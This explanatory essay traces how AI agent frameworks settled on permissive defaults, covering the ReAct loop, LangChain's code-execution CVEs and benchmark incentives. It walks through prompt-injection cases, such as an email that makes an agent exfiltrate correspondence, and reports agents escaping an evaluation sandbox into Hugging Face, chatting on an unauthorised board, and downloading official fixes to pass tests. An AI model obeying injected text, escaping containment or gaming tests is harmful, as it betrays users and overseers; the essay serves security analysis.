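# How design defaults in AI agent frameworks are set and why they persist

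## What an agent loop is and which choices it makes by default

An AI agent is a language model placed in a loop that lets it call tools and act on the results. A tool is any function that ordinary software can run when the model outputs a call to it, such as reading a file, searching the web, running a command or sending an email. While a chatbot without tools can only answer with text, an agent can edit code, move files and write to people, sometimes through dozens of steps that nobody reviews individually.

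Many developers build agents from a framework, a reusable library that supplies the common parts. Before the first user types a request, the framework's makers have already decided who chooses the next action, where code runs, whose passwords and access keys the agent holds, and what it may do without asking. These decisions are defaults, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as what the system does before any user configuration.

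### The loop, step by step

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as it runs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. The software first assembles a context, which is the text the model will read: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. It sends the context to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model has requested a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the context and sends the whole thing back. The cycle ends when a reply contains no tool call. In pseudocode:

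```
context = [instructions, tool_descriptions, user_request]
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    append reply to context
    if reply has no tool call:
        return reply to the user
    if permitted(reply.tool_call):
        result = execute(reply.tool_call)
    else:
        result = "refused"
    append result to context
```

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the company's agent-building kit, illustrates the cycle with a small job, repairing failing tests. The model first calls a tool to run the test suite, which returns three failures. In its second reply it calls tools to read two files, and in its third it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. Its fourth reply contains only a sentence reporting the repair and no tool call, so the loop stops. No one scripted this sequence in advance. Interleaving a model's reasoning with its actions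 goes back to a research method named ReAct.

The model acts on the computer only by emitting text that names a tool and its arguments. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the call. The harness also runs the agent loop, supplies the tools and enforces whatever limits exist. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives four necessary conditions: the loop, tools through which the model can alter its surroundings, active management of the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates. A cap on the number of tool calls satisfies the last condition, so a system can meet it and still give the model unrestricted access to its owner's files. Without the `permitted` check, the loop in the pseudocode would still repair the tests, but it would not stop to ask anyone for approval.

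The boundary between a harness and a framework is less clear. Chase (2025), who makes such packages at LangChain, writes in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses* that a framework offers abstractions and a standard way to build, while a harness adds default prompts, tools and ready-made handling of tool calls. He concedes that the lines are blurry, and de Macedo observes that many frameworks embed a minimal harness. This overlap matters for the study of defaults because a developer who adopts such a framework also adopts its embedded harness.

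Some defaults are settings. Anthropic's kit does not limit the number of steps an agent may take, but a developer can set a limit by adding one argument. Other defaults are architectural, meaning they are part of a system's structure and changing them requires a redesign. The clearest example is the single growing context. In Codex, the context at each step is an exact prefix of the next, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation and keeps costs down. A developer who wanted to keep outside text away from the user's instructions would have to build a different loop, because there is no setting for it.

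### Six choices

Anyone who writes an agent loop settles six matters, with or without thinking about them.

1. Who picks the next action. In the standard loop the model does, on the basis of everything it has read so far. The alternative is a fixed sequence in code, with the model filling in the content of each step. De Macedo puts fixed sequences outside his definition of a harness altogether, so this choice comes close to deciding whether the thing is an agent.

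2. How tool output enters the context. The pseudocode appends it to the same list that holds the user's request. Codex does attach labels. Messages carry a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), and tool output goes in as an item of its own type. But the labels are information for the model to weigh, and it can weigh them wrongly.

3. Whose credentials the agent uses. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to other systems who is asking. The least work is to hand over the user's own, and then a mail server or database cannot tell the agent from the person. The alternative is a separate identity with narrower rights.

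4. Where code runs. It can run directly on the user's machine with the user's privileges, or in a sandbox, an enclosure, enforced by the operating system or a container, that limits which files and networks a program can reach. De Macedo rates this kind of containment the strongest control, since it does not depend on the model's cooperation. It can also be partial. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the program's own command-line tool. Tools that a user connects from outside, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used standard for that purpose, have to enforce their own limits.

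5. What needs approval. A permission prompt is a request that a person approve an action before the agent takes it. A harness can show one before every action, before some kinds of action, or never. In Anthropic's kit a refusal goes back to the model as the result of the tool call, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

6. Which networks the agent can reach. It may be able to contact any address on the internet or only those on a list, and the answer affects whether anything it has read can leave.

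### An email that contains instructions

Suppose an agent can read a user's email and send replies, and the user asks it to deal with the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an ordinary enquiry followed by text telling whoever processes it to gather confidential correspondence and send it to an outside address. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a similar example.

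This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct injection the attacker is the person typing to the agent, and in indirect injection, as in the email example, it is whoever supplied the outside material. NIST, the US standards institute, calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it makes an agent take harmful actions. The paper cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that came to light in mid-2025. A crafted email could make the assistant send out sensitive data with no action by the user.

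A model can obey instructions in a stranger's letter because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training it to prefer its user's instructions or by marking outside material as data, but he doubts that such measures will ever stop attacks completely. His definition of prompt injection places the fault in the design, because developers join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the model's answer as though a boundary existed.

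Working out what an attacker could gain requires a threat model, which states who might attack a system, by what route, and what must be protected. For the email agent, the attacker is anyone who knows the user's address, the route is the body of a message, and the things to protect are the rest of the mailbox and the ability to send email in the user's name. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) give a fuller threat model for an agent that holds its user's card details and can make payments. They assume that the user is honest and that the adversary controls some outside service. In their example, a flight-search tool returns its results with a note telling the agent to authorise a fraudulent payment of $500. They also assume that the defender has full control over the agent's design, which is generous, because a developer using someone else's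 framework can change the settings easily but can change the structure only by rewriting it.

Whether the stranger's email does harm depends on the six choices, some more than others. Here the model picks each step and reads the stranger's text in the same context as the user's request, so the injected text can add steps to the job, such as searching the mailbox, composing a message and sending it. If the developer had fixed the sequence in code (open one message, draft a reply to its sender, stop) and shown the model only that message, the same text could do little more than spoil the wording of one reply.

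If the injection works, how much the attacker can steal depends on the agent's credentials. An agent with full access to the mailbox can find the confidential letters, but one that can open only the current conversation cannot reach them. With full access, the mail server will treat the agent's search as the user's own. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's letter could not search the user's mailbox, because the stranger cannot.

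A sandbox around the user's command line would not stop the agent from sending out the correspondence, because the agent calls a mail service that sends the message from its own computers. If the same agent could also run commands, the sandbox would matter a great deal, because the injected text could then make the agent access files and stored passwords. A limit on recipients would help more than a list of permitted network addresses, because that list must include the mail service, which delivers to anyone.

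The remaining safeguard is user approval. A permission prompt before each outgoing message would show the unfamiliar recipient and the confidential text, and a user who read it would refuse. But this works only while the user pays attention, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through such prompts may provide only the illusion of oversight. A prompt that asks once whether the agent may send mail, and remembers the answer, gives no protection here because the user approved replies before the stranger's message arrived.

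The leak therefore requires one agent to have private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term the Forum repeats. Its remedies for the email case each remove one part: the agent processes mail only from trusted senders, sees less of the inbox, or sends only to approved recipients. Each remedy makes the agent less useful. For example, a shop can't use an agent that ignores strangers to answer enquiries from them. The remedies also leave gaps, since an agent limited to approved recipients can still send one of them a false message in the user's name.

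### The standard for judging a default

Security engineers have had a standard for deciding what a system should do by default since 1975, when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles, two of which apply directly to defaults.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, designers should "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so the system denies access unless a listed condition allows it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets a permission that someone needs, the system refuses, the person complains, and the designer fixes it. A forgotten prohibition lets access through, and normal use may never reveal the error. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error.

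An email agent with access to the whole mailbox and no limit on recipients departs from both. A single product can also meet the standard on one choice and miss it on another. In the default mode of Anthropic's kit, a tool call that no rule covers goes to an approval function written by the developer, and is denied if the developer hasn't written one. That default is fail-safe, but the same kit has no spending limit unless someone sets one.

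Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to the systems Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. In one of their examples, an airline's reservation agents may make and cancel bookings but may not print the passenger list. The airline can set that rule because it knows what the job involves. People use an agent loop largely because they don't know the steps in advance, and Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed, hand-written access rules soon become outdated when plans change mid-task. The Forum lists granting an agent permissions for a single task and removing them afterwards as an open research problem. Broad access is therefore not always careless, since the product needs some of it to be useful.

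Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They saw a violation as a sign of possible trouble, which the designer should review and either account for or show to be unimportant. They also asked that protection be easy enough for people to use routinely and correctly. By these standards, a permissive default can be defensible if somebody considered possible attacks and accepted the risk. But developers face pressure to grant permissions without weighing that risk. They notice a missing permission the same day, when the agent cannot finish a task, but may notice an excessive one only when somebody attacks.

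This raises two questions. How did the people who built the widely used agent loops arrive at these six choices, and how much did analysis of attackers influence them? And once developers have built many agents on those choices, what does it take to change them?

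## How the ReAct loop passed from a paper into open-source frameworks

The loop that agent frameworks use today took its form in October 2022, when seven researchers at Princeton University and Google published *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a new way of prompting a language model. *ReAct* combined chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, with having the model choose actions. Earlier work had mostly studied the two techniques separately.

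### Thought, action, observation

A ReAct run is a text that grows step by step. The model writes a thought, for example that it must look up one person before it can identify another. It then writes an action in a fixed form, such as `search[entity]`. The software appends the result, which is called an observation.

In the paper's notation, the agent at step t chooses an action a_t based on a context c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., a_{t-1}, o_t), the list of all observations and actions so far. Yao and colleagues expanded the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. A thought is an action from L. It doesn't affect the outside world or produce an observation, but it becomes part of the context and so affects what the model does next.

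ReAct needed no training. The researchers put one to six worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a large Google model. A person wrote each example by solving a task and typing their thoughts alongside their actions. WebGPT, an OpenAI system from the year before that answered questions by browsing the web, had relied on expensive human feedback and reinforcement learning, so ReAct was far cheaper to copy. The paper printed all its prompts and linked to code for GPT-3, which outside developers could already use.

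In the paper's tests, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning without actions on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, answering 27.4% correctly against 29.4%. It did better on FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, scoring 60.9% against 56.3%. The gains were larger on tasks that consisted of actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded 71% of the time and the average prompt 57%. The best prompt without thoughts succeeded 45% of the time, and an agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task 37%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product in 40% of cases, compared with about 30% without thoughts and 59.6% for expert humans.

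Yao and colleagues also read a sample of the HotpotQA failures and attributed 23% of them to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. They treated this as an accuracy problem. It was also an early sign that the text a tool returns can disrupt an agent's work, though nobody in these experiments was trying to cause that.

The ethics statement in the ReAct paper warns that a model connected to the outside world might look up private information or take harmful actions. The experiments limited this risk by restricting the model to Wikipedia and WebShop, which hold no private information, and by leaving dangerous actions off the list available to it. The model could not make real purchases or edit Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia tasks, it had only three actions: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer.

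Every agent loop involves six design choices. ReAct made two of them in the way that is now standard, by letting the model pick the next action and putting all tool output into one shared context. The other four hardly came up. The agent held no one's credentials, ran no code, and could reach only one website or a simulation. It needed no permission prompts because even the worst action available was harmless. The limited list of actions was the only protection, so a developer who copied the loop and added more actions would lose it.

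### A side project built from public examples

In the same month, Harrison Chase began LangChain, which became one of the most popular agent frameworks. In a 2023 interview for Latent Space's *The Point of LangChain*, he said he was about to leave his job and had been going to meetups where a few people were experimenting with language models. He noticed that they kept building the same things, and thought turning the common parts into a library would make "a cool side project". He built and launched the first version between 16 and 25 October 2022.

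It contained three ready-made applications. NatBot was a web-browsing agent by the technology executive Nat Friedman. LLM Math had the model write code for calculations, since GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic. Self-Ask answered a question by breaking it into searches. Chase said he took all three from open-source or academic examples because the people doing this work seriously were founding companies, and he couldn't use their code. The project's introductory file also included a credit to "a few projects seen on Twitter" (LangChain, 2022).

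This account suggests how permissive defaults could enter the framework without anyone arguing for them. Chase could copy only demonstrations, which their developers ran on their own machines with their own questions. He had no access to code written for paying customers, where someone might have had to think about hostile users.

On 26 October, two days after the first public commit, Chase added a ReAct chain with a link to the paper. A chain is LangChain's term for a sequence of model calls and other steps. In his note on the change, Chase expressed doubt only about whether he had designed the interface to the document store well. This first version kept the paper's restriction that the agent could only search and look things up in a collection of documents.

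The restriction became optional within a month. LangChain's *Agents* (2022), a documentation page from late November, describes a second ReAct agent that accepts any number of tools and chooses among them by reading their descriptions. By 19 December, the tools LangChain (2022) offered included one that fetched any web page and one that ran commands in a terminal. An early LangChain tool list also includes a Python shell. An agent had these tools only if a developer added them, but the terminal tool, once added, ran whatever command the model wrote.

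Chase (2025), in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, recalls a package of perhaps 800 lines with "no grand plan" behind it. He added integrations with other products and templates that let a newcomer build an application in five lines of code. He writes that the library was the fastest way to get started, but "we traded power for ease of use". He is referring to developers' difficulty customising it, not to security, but the early design goals he describes do not include protection from attackers.

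### Code that the model wrote

The first serious flaws appeared in the simplest components. LLM Math inserted the user's question into a prompt that asked the model for Python code, ran the code that came back, and returned the result. The design relied on a prompt about mathematics producing only mathematical code, but a user could enter an instruction instead of a sum and have the model write some other program, which the server would then run.

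NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, by the company's red team (staff who attack systems to find weaknesses), describes this flaw and two others like it. In each, LangChain passed text from the model to something powerful without checking it. An outsider first reported the LLM Math flaw on LangChain's public issue tracker on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. When no immediate fix came, NVIDIA asked at the end of March for an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The resulting entry, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), dates from 5 April. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. OSV's *GHSA-57fc-8q82-gfp3* (2023) gives the same score to a similar flaw in PALChain, another component that ran model-written Python.

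| Component | What the model's text controlled | First report or advisory | What LangChain did |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Math | Python code run on the server | 30 January 2023 | Closed the reported exploit by version 0.0.141 |
| API chain | The web address the server contacted | 20 April 2023 | Removed it from the core library, after version 0.0.193 |
| SQL chain | Commands sent to a database | 20 April 2023 | Removed it from the core library, after version 0.0.193 |
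| PALChain | Python code run on the server | 6 July 2023 | Moved it to a separate package, later added an opt-in flag |
| Data-frame agents | Python code run on the server | 2023 | Moved them to a separate package, later added an opt-in flag |

NVIDIA's team stressed that the three flaws it examined were in chains that seemed to serve largely as examples, rather than in LangChain's core. The flaws are also limited evidence about the ReAct loop. LLM Math follows a fixed sequence in which the model does not choose its next step. But the data-frame agents in the last row do run the loop. They answer questions about data tables by writing Python, and their default type was the ReAct agent of November 2022.

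LangChain's main response came on 31 July 2023, in a post titled *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental*. LangChain (2023) said that the project had started as "highly experimental" and had included risky uses because they extended what was possible. The company moved every component with a CVE into a separate package, saying it wanted to make the core more robust and add experimental features faster.

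LangChain's data-frame agent remained exploitable after its developers moved the code to the experimental package, according to Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier*. The consumer organisation had hired a firm, Include Security, to review an application it had built with the agent. Vulnerability databases listed the agent's flaw as fixed from version 0.0.325, but the reviewers found that LangChain's developers had announced the code's deprecation and then only moved it. The reviewers also found earlier discussions in which contributors had proposed a restricted form of Python, a container, and a sandbox based on WebAssembly. An automated assistant had closed those threads for inactivity.

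These proposals failed partly because the problem is hard. In *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023), a developer who had received an automatic alert about one of the flaws wrote that passing model output to Python's `exec` function was a very bad idea. The developer also conceded that sandboxes are hard to get right and that one promising approach worked less well with the standard version of Python. More conventional flaws had clearer fixes. In October 2023, Palo Alto Networks reported a vulnerability in the component that loads every page listed in a website's sitemap, and LangChain patched it in version 0.0.317.

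The default changed around the middle of 2024. In *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl*, Eugene Yurtsev of LangChain added a setting, `allow_dangerous_code`, to PALChain and the data-frame agents. It is false by default, and unless the developer changes it, the component stops with an error that explains the danger. The documentation for the pandas version includes instructions to use a sandbox and keep untrusted input away from the agent. LangChain made a similar change to its web-request tools in *Add dangerous parameter to requests tool*.

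By Saltzer and Schroeder's standard this is a fail-safe default, and it came about a year after the PALChain advisory. But it protects users only if the developer leaves it unchanged. Langflow, a tool for assembling agents from LangChain components, set the flag to true in its own code for a component that reads spreadsheet files. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), an attacker could therefore use prompt injection to run any command on the server. Langflow's users had never made the choice that the flag was supposed to force. The flag also provides no sandbox. LangChain's current security policy recommends narrow permissions and containers, and advises developers to assume that a model will misuse any access it has, but it leaves all of this to them.

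### AutoGPT, BabyAGI and function calling

The loop reached a much larger audience in the spring of 2023 with AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released at the end of March. The user gave it a goal, and GPT-4 pursued that goal by searching the web, writing files and running code. In Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Chase later said that AutoGPT captured people's imagination because it was just a model in a loop, "completely deciding what to do". He added that neither the models nor the software around them was good enough at the time.

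By default, AutoGPT displayed each proposed command and waited for the user to approve it. The user could also approve a number of steps in advance, or opt in to continuous mode, which required no approval. The project's instructions advised against continuous mode, warning that the agent might run forever or do things its user would not normally authorise. AutoGPT's default was more cautious than that of LangChain's tool-using agents, although AutoGPT was its author's first open-source project. The warning concerned agents that go wrong on their own, and did not address instructions planted on a web page by a stranger.

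BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima published a few days later, had no approval step. It took the first task from a list, asked the model to do it, asked for new tasks based on the result, reordered the list and repeated the cycle indefinitely. In the first version, "doing" a task only meant writing text about it. The program had no tools for changing files or sending messages, so a runaway loop could do little except waste money on model calls. Like ReAct, it could run without approval at little risk because its actions were so limited.

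Function calling, which OpenAI introduced on 13 June 2023, changed the mechanics of the loop. Until then, an agent's actions were ordinary text in an agreed format. The framework searched the model's reply for a line in that format, and failed if the model had worded it differently. With function calling, the developer sends OpenAI a structured description of each available function along with the conversation. OpenAI had trained its models to recognise when a function would help and to reply with the function's name and arguments in a fixed data format. The developer's software still runs the function and sends back the result.

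This took over part of what frameworks had done. Latent Space noted that it reduced the need for LangChain's output parsers, the code that extracted actions from text. LangChain eventually deprecated its original ReAct chain. The structure outlasted the text format, though, as the model still chose the next action and the result still went back into its context. In 2025, Chase's company rebuilt its framework around what Chase calls the "core tool-calling loop that is now synonymous with 'agents'".

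OpenAI also warned in its announcement that instructions in untrusted tool output could cause a model to take unintended actions, and pointed to a working example. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user for confirmation before an agent sent an email, posted online or bought something. The interface enforced neither recommendation, so an agent could run without either precaution.

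### Whether ReAct worked for the reasons given

If the loop spread because it worked well, the reason it worked matters. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested the ReAct paper's explanation of why the loop worked. They altered the worked examples in ReAct's ALFWorld prompts and ran the new prompts on two versions of GPT-3.5, on GPT-4 and on Claude 3 Opus.

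First they moved all the thoughts in an example to the beginning, so that reasoning no longer alternated with action. If alternating helped, performance should have dropped. Instead, it rose for all three OpenAI models, from 23.3% to 43.3% for GPT-4, and fell slightly for Claude, from 56.6% to 50%. Next they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task. GPT-4 still scored above its original 23.3%, at 36.6%, but Claude fell to 30%, so the content of the thoughts seemed to matter for one of the four models.

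The choice of examples had the largest effect. Yao and colleagues had always shown the model two solved tasks of the same type as the one it faced. When Verma and colleagues used two examples of a different type, from the same simulated household and with mostly the same actions, every model's success rate fell to between 0% and 6.6%. Replacing object names in the examples with synonyms cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6%. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were largely imitating similar examples, and that reasoning explained little of the gain.

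The study covers one game, and only 60 tasks each for GPT-4 and Claude. Its experiments call into question the value of interleaved thoughts and the belief that a ReAct prompt would carry over to new tasks. They don't test the loop itself, because in every variant the model still acted, read the result and acted again.

LangChain's general-purpose agent of November 2022 chose tools from their descriptions alone. It left out worked examples of similar tasks, the part of ReAct that Verma and colleagues later found to matter most. The version of ReAct that developers adopted therefore lacked the restricted action list that had made the experiments safe and, if Verma and colleagues are right, much of what had made them succeed. That fits Chase's recollection that early agents captured the imagination but did not yet work reliably.

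The finding matters little in practice for current models. Developers no longer depend on a few examples in a prompt to teach the loop, because AI companies train their models to call tools. Chase says that by 2025, successful products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a model in a plain loop and managed its context carefully. Failures caused by the word "cupboard" in an example from 2024 are poor evidence about those systems. The study matters more for the history, because it shows that developers settled on the loop before anyone had established why it worked.

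### What people knew at the time

In December 2021, the WebGPT team had already considered the risk of giving a model access to the live web. They wrote that a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer. They judged the danger very low because their system could only send search queries and follow existing links. ReAct's ethics statement gives the same example and describes the same kind of safeguard.

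Both teams, however, were thinking about what the model might do by itself. Attackers entered the discussion on 12 September 2022, when the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in a blog post and compared it to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. That was six weeks before Chase published LangChain. The cases discussed at the time were direct injections, and Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in February 2023. AutoGPT appeared about five weeks later, and function calling followed in June.

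Ignorance is therefore a partial excuse for what developers did in the autumn of 2022 and a poor one for what they did later. Indirect injection did not yet have a name when Chase added ReAct to his library. But an attack on LLM Math needed only direct injection, which was already public, and the rule against executing text from strangers is far older than language models. The idea that a model's output counts as such text was new. NVIDIA later stated the general rule that developers should treat anything a model produces as controlled by whoever supplied any part of its input.

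A better defence of the first LangChain is that it was a reasonable prototype, built by one person as a side project. Someone who runs LLM Math on a laptop to answer their own questions faces no attacker, because the only person who can inject a command already owns the machine. The danger arose when developers put the same code behind a public website. Saltzer and Schroeder's standard requires a designer to weigh possible attacks. Chase's published accounts, an interview and a retrospective, give no sign that he did, but they are not complete records of what he thought.

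That defence weakens early in 2023, because LangChain's developers had a public report of the problem from 30 January. Chase and his co-founder started a company that winter, and by April it had raised a $10 million seed round. Yet the SQL and API chains remained exploitable for months, and the data-frame agents ran model-written code without an opt-in until the following year. The developers knew of the risk and discussed remedies, but they put off the fixes and kept the features available while they worked on other things. One of LangChain's stated principles, in *Enabling every company to own their intelligence*, is still to release first versions "earlier than is comfortable".

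OpenAI's case is clearer because it announced the interface and the warning together. The company had identified the attack and knew of two precautions, but left both to developers. It had some reason to, since a general interface cannot distinguish dangerous functions from harmless ones, and requiring confirmation before every call would have ruined harmless uses such as checking the weather. In April 2023, Willison had already proposed splitting an agent between two models so that the one with access to tools never receives untrusted text. That would have required developers to build a different kind of agent, whereas function calling made the existing kind easier to build.

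## How benchmarks and model training favour loops without checks

A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic test for each. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and the harnesses around them. Nobody approves commands during a run, and the score usually records only whether the agent finished each task. AI companies train models under similar conditions. Developers therefore measure and improve agents in loops without permission prompts, even when their products include those prompts.

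### Why nobody approves the actions

SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, has 500 programming tasks. If an agent takes 20 actions on each task and needs approval for every action, someone has to answer 10,000 permission prompts. At ten seconds each, that takes about 28 hours for one run of one model.

Twenty actions was a realistic figure in 2024. That year, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues reported in *SWE-agent* a median of 12 steps for the tasks their agent solved and a mean of 21 for those it failed. Agents now take many more steps on hard tasks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps per task in Claude Code and 141 in a simpler harness. Approving 141 steps on each of all 45 tasks would take nearly 18 hours in total.

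A single benchmark run is rarely enough. When Liu and Han repeated runs on the hard tasks without changing anything, typically 13% of the tasks switched between pass and fail. Researchers also run many tasks at once. An example in the documentation of Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, starts 32 trials in parallel. If each trial proposed an action every 30 seconds and every action needed approval, a permission prompt would appear about once a second.

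A human approver would also distort the measurement. A careful person would block mistakes that a careless one would let through, so the score would depend partly on who was approving.

Benchmarks usually score agents by pass rate, the share of attempted tasks whose tests pass. This score does not fall if an agent reads a password file or deletes an unrelated folder on the way to a correct answer. A permission check can therefore do little to raise the score, but it can easily lower it. If a check wrongly refuses one necessary action in a hundred, the chance of at least one wrong refusal over 20 actions is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Over 141 actions it is about 76%. The agent can often find another way, so a refusal need not make it fail the task, but finding another way takes time and money.

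### Full control of a disposable container

Each task in SWE-bench is an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the issue and a copy of the project, and edits the code. The benchmark's software then runs tests on the result, and the task counts as solved if they all pass.

SWE-agent, the harness that Yang and colleagues built at Princeton for this benchmark, runs a ReAct-style loop. They tested whether a model works better with commands designed for it than with an ordinary Linux shell. Their file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, and a search returns at most 50 results. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the full benchmark's 2,294 tasks, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system, which was not interactive. On a 300-task subset, it solved 18%, compared with 11% for an agent with only the shell.

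Yang and colleagues chose these features by reading runs on a development set and trying many configurations to see which scored best. SWE-agent has what they call guardrails, including one that rejects any edit that would introduce a syntax error. Removing it lowered the score on the subset from 18% to 15%. A guardrail that protected the computer's owner, rather than catching the agent's typing mistakes, would have had no effect on the score they were optimising.

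The same group later released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It uses only Bash, the standard Linux command shell, with no special commands, and each step adds to a single message history. The developers explain that models had improved so much in a year that most of the earlier tools were unnecessary, and they report a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. They kept the single shared context and the model's free choice of the next action, but removed the structure around them.

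Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, such as building the Linux kernel or configuring a network. It launched in 2025 with 80 tasks, each with a Docker container (an isolated environment that the evaluator can delete afterwards), a human-verified solution and a set of tests. Terminal-Bench assumed agents would run in a sandbox "given their current unreliability". The concern was that agents would make mistakes, not that a stranger would plant instructions, which was reasonable because contributors had written and checked the tasks by hand.

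Terminal-Bench's developers also built a reference agent, Terminus. According to *Terminus* (2025), existing products made poor scientific instruments, partly because some frequently asked for approval or allowed only certain commands. The developers attributed these restrictions to "well-placed security concerns". Terminus instead has complete control of its container and never asks the user for anything. Its only tool is a terminal session to which it sends keystrokes. The developers called it inappropriate for sensitive environments where it could do irreparable damage.

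This departure from least privilege is defensible by Saltzer and Schroeder's standard, because the designers considered the danger and accepted it on the stated condition that the agent runs in a sandbox. Harbor's *Terminus-2*, the current version, also comes with a recommendation to use a sandbox. It allows an agent a million turns per task unless the evaluator sets a lower limit.

Evaluators do restrict agents when open access would make the scores invalid. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had access to the web, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the official fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network traffic except calls to the model. A similar block would also stop an agent on a developer's laptop from sending stolen files to a stranger, but the developer would lose useful network access and see no benefit.

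The arrangement depends on the isolation working. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, reported in August that many of the agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board.

### The same code on a developer's own machine

A developer can move mini-SWE-agent between a container and a laptop with one change. On a laptop, the harness executes each command with `subprocess.run`, Python's usual function for starting another program. To run commands inside a container, the developer replaces that function with `docker exec`. This is very convenient for research, as the project's developers say.

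But that one function changes three of the six choices in an agent loop, while the loop itself stays the same. Commands now run on the developer's own computer, with access to the developer's stored credentials and network connection. The short Python example on the project page pairs the default agent with `LocalEnvironment`, which runs commands directly, and asks the agent to write a sudoku game. A developer who copies this example gets neither a container nor a confirmation step. The package's command-line program, by contrast, asks the user to confirm each command unless the user selects a mode called "yolo".

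An agent also reads different material on a laptop than in a benchmark. Benchmark designers select the text in their tasks, whereas an agent on a laptop may read a web page, a downloaded package or an issue that a stranger filed. If the loop runs unattended, prompt injection can do little damage in a disposable container, but on a laptop it can compromise everything the owner can open.

Other harnesses handle the move from a container to a person's computer differently. The legacy local mode of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, runs without any isolation, and its documentation includes a prominent security warning. Harbor recommends Terminus-2 only for sandboxes. Commercial products usually move the other way, from a person's computer into a container. Harbor installs most agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, inside the task's container and runs them in headless mode, meaning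 without an interface for a person.

When Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, runs in headless mode, it denies any tool call that needs approval, because nobody is there to give it. This default is fail-safe, but the user can allow every call with `--auto-approve` unless an administrator has disabled that option. An evaluator who wants a high score has good reason to use it, since the task may require a command that Vibe would otherwise deny.

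### How far benchmarks shaped products

It would be easy to conclude that products have permissive loops because benchmarks rewarded them. The evidence for that is mostly suggestive.

The clearest case of shared code is mini-SWE-agent, which its developers promote both as a research baseline and as a tool for daily work. They list Meta, NVIDIA and IBM among its users, although a company may use it only to test models. Coder's *Terminal Benchmarking* describes an adapter, included with the company's coding product Mux, that runs Mux's normal backend on Terminal-Bench without opening a window. Here the code went from the product to the benchmark. The adapter shows that Coder maintains a way to run Mux unattended, but customers want that anyway for scripts and automated testing.

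Companies have an incentive to score well. Liu and Han cite the developer Zhipu AI, which advertised its harness as scoring 2.4 points higher than Claude Code with the same model. They calculate that a comparison on 445 tasks reliably detects only differences of about 5 points or more, so companies may be competing over gains that would disappear in a second run. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, object that leaderboards omit much of what users care about, including how much supervision an agent needs. In their tests of three harnesses with two models, pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but the number of tokens (the units of text that models process and companies bill for) used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

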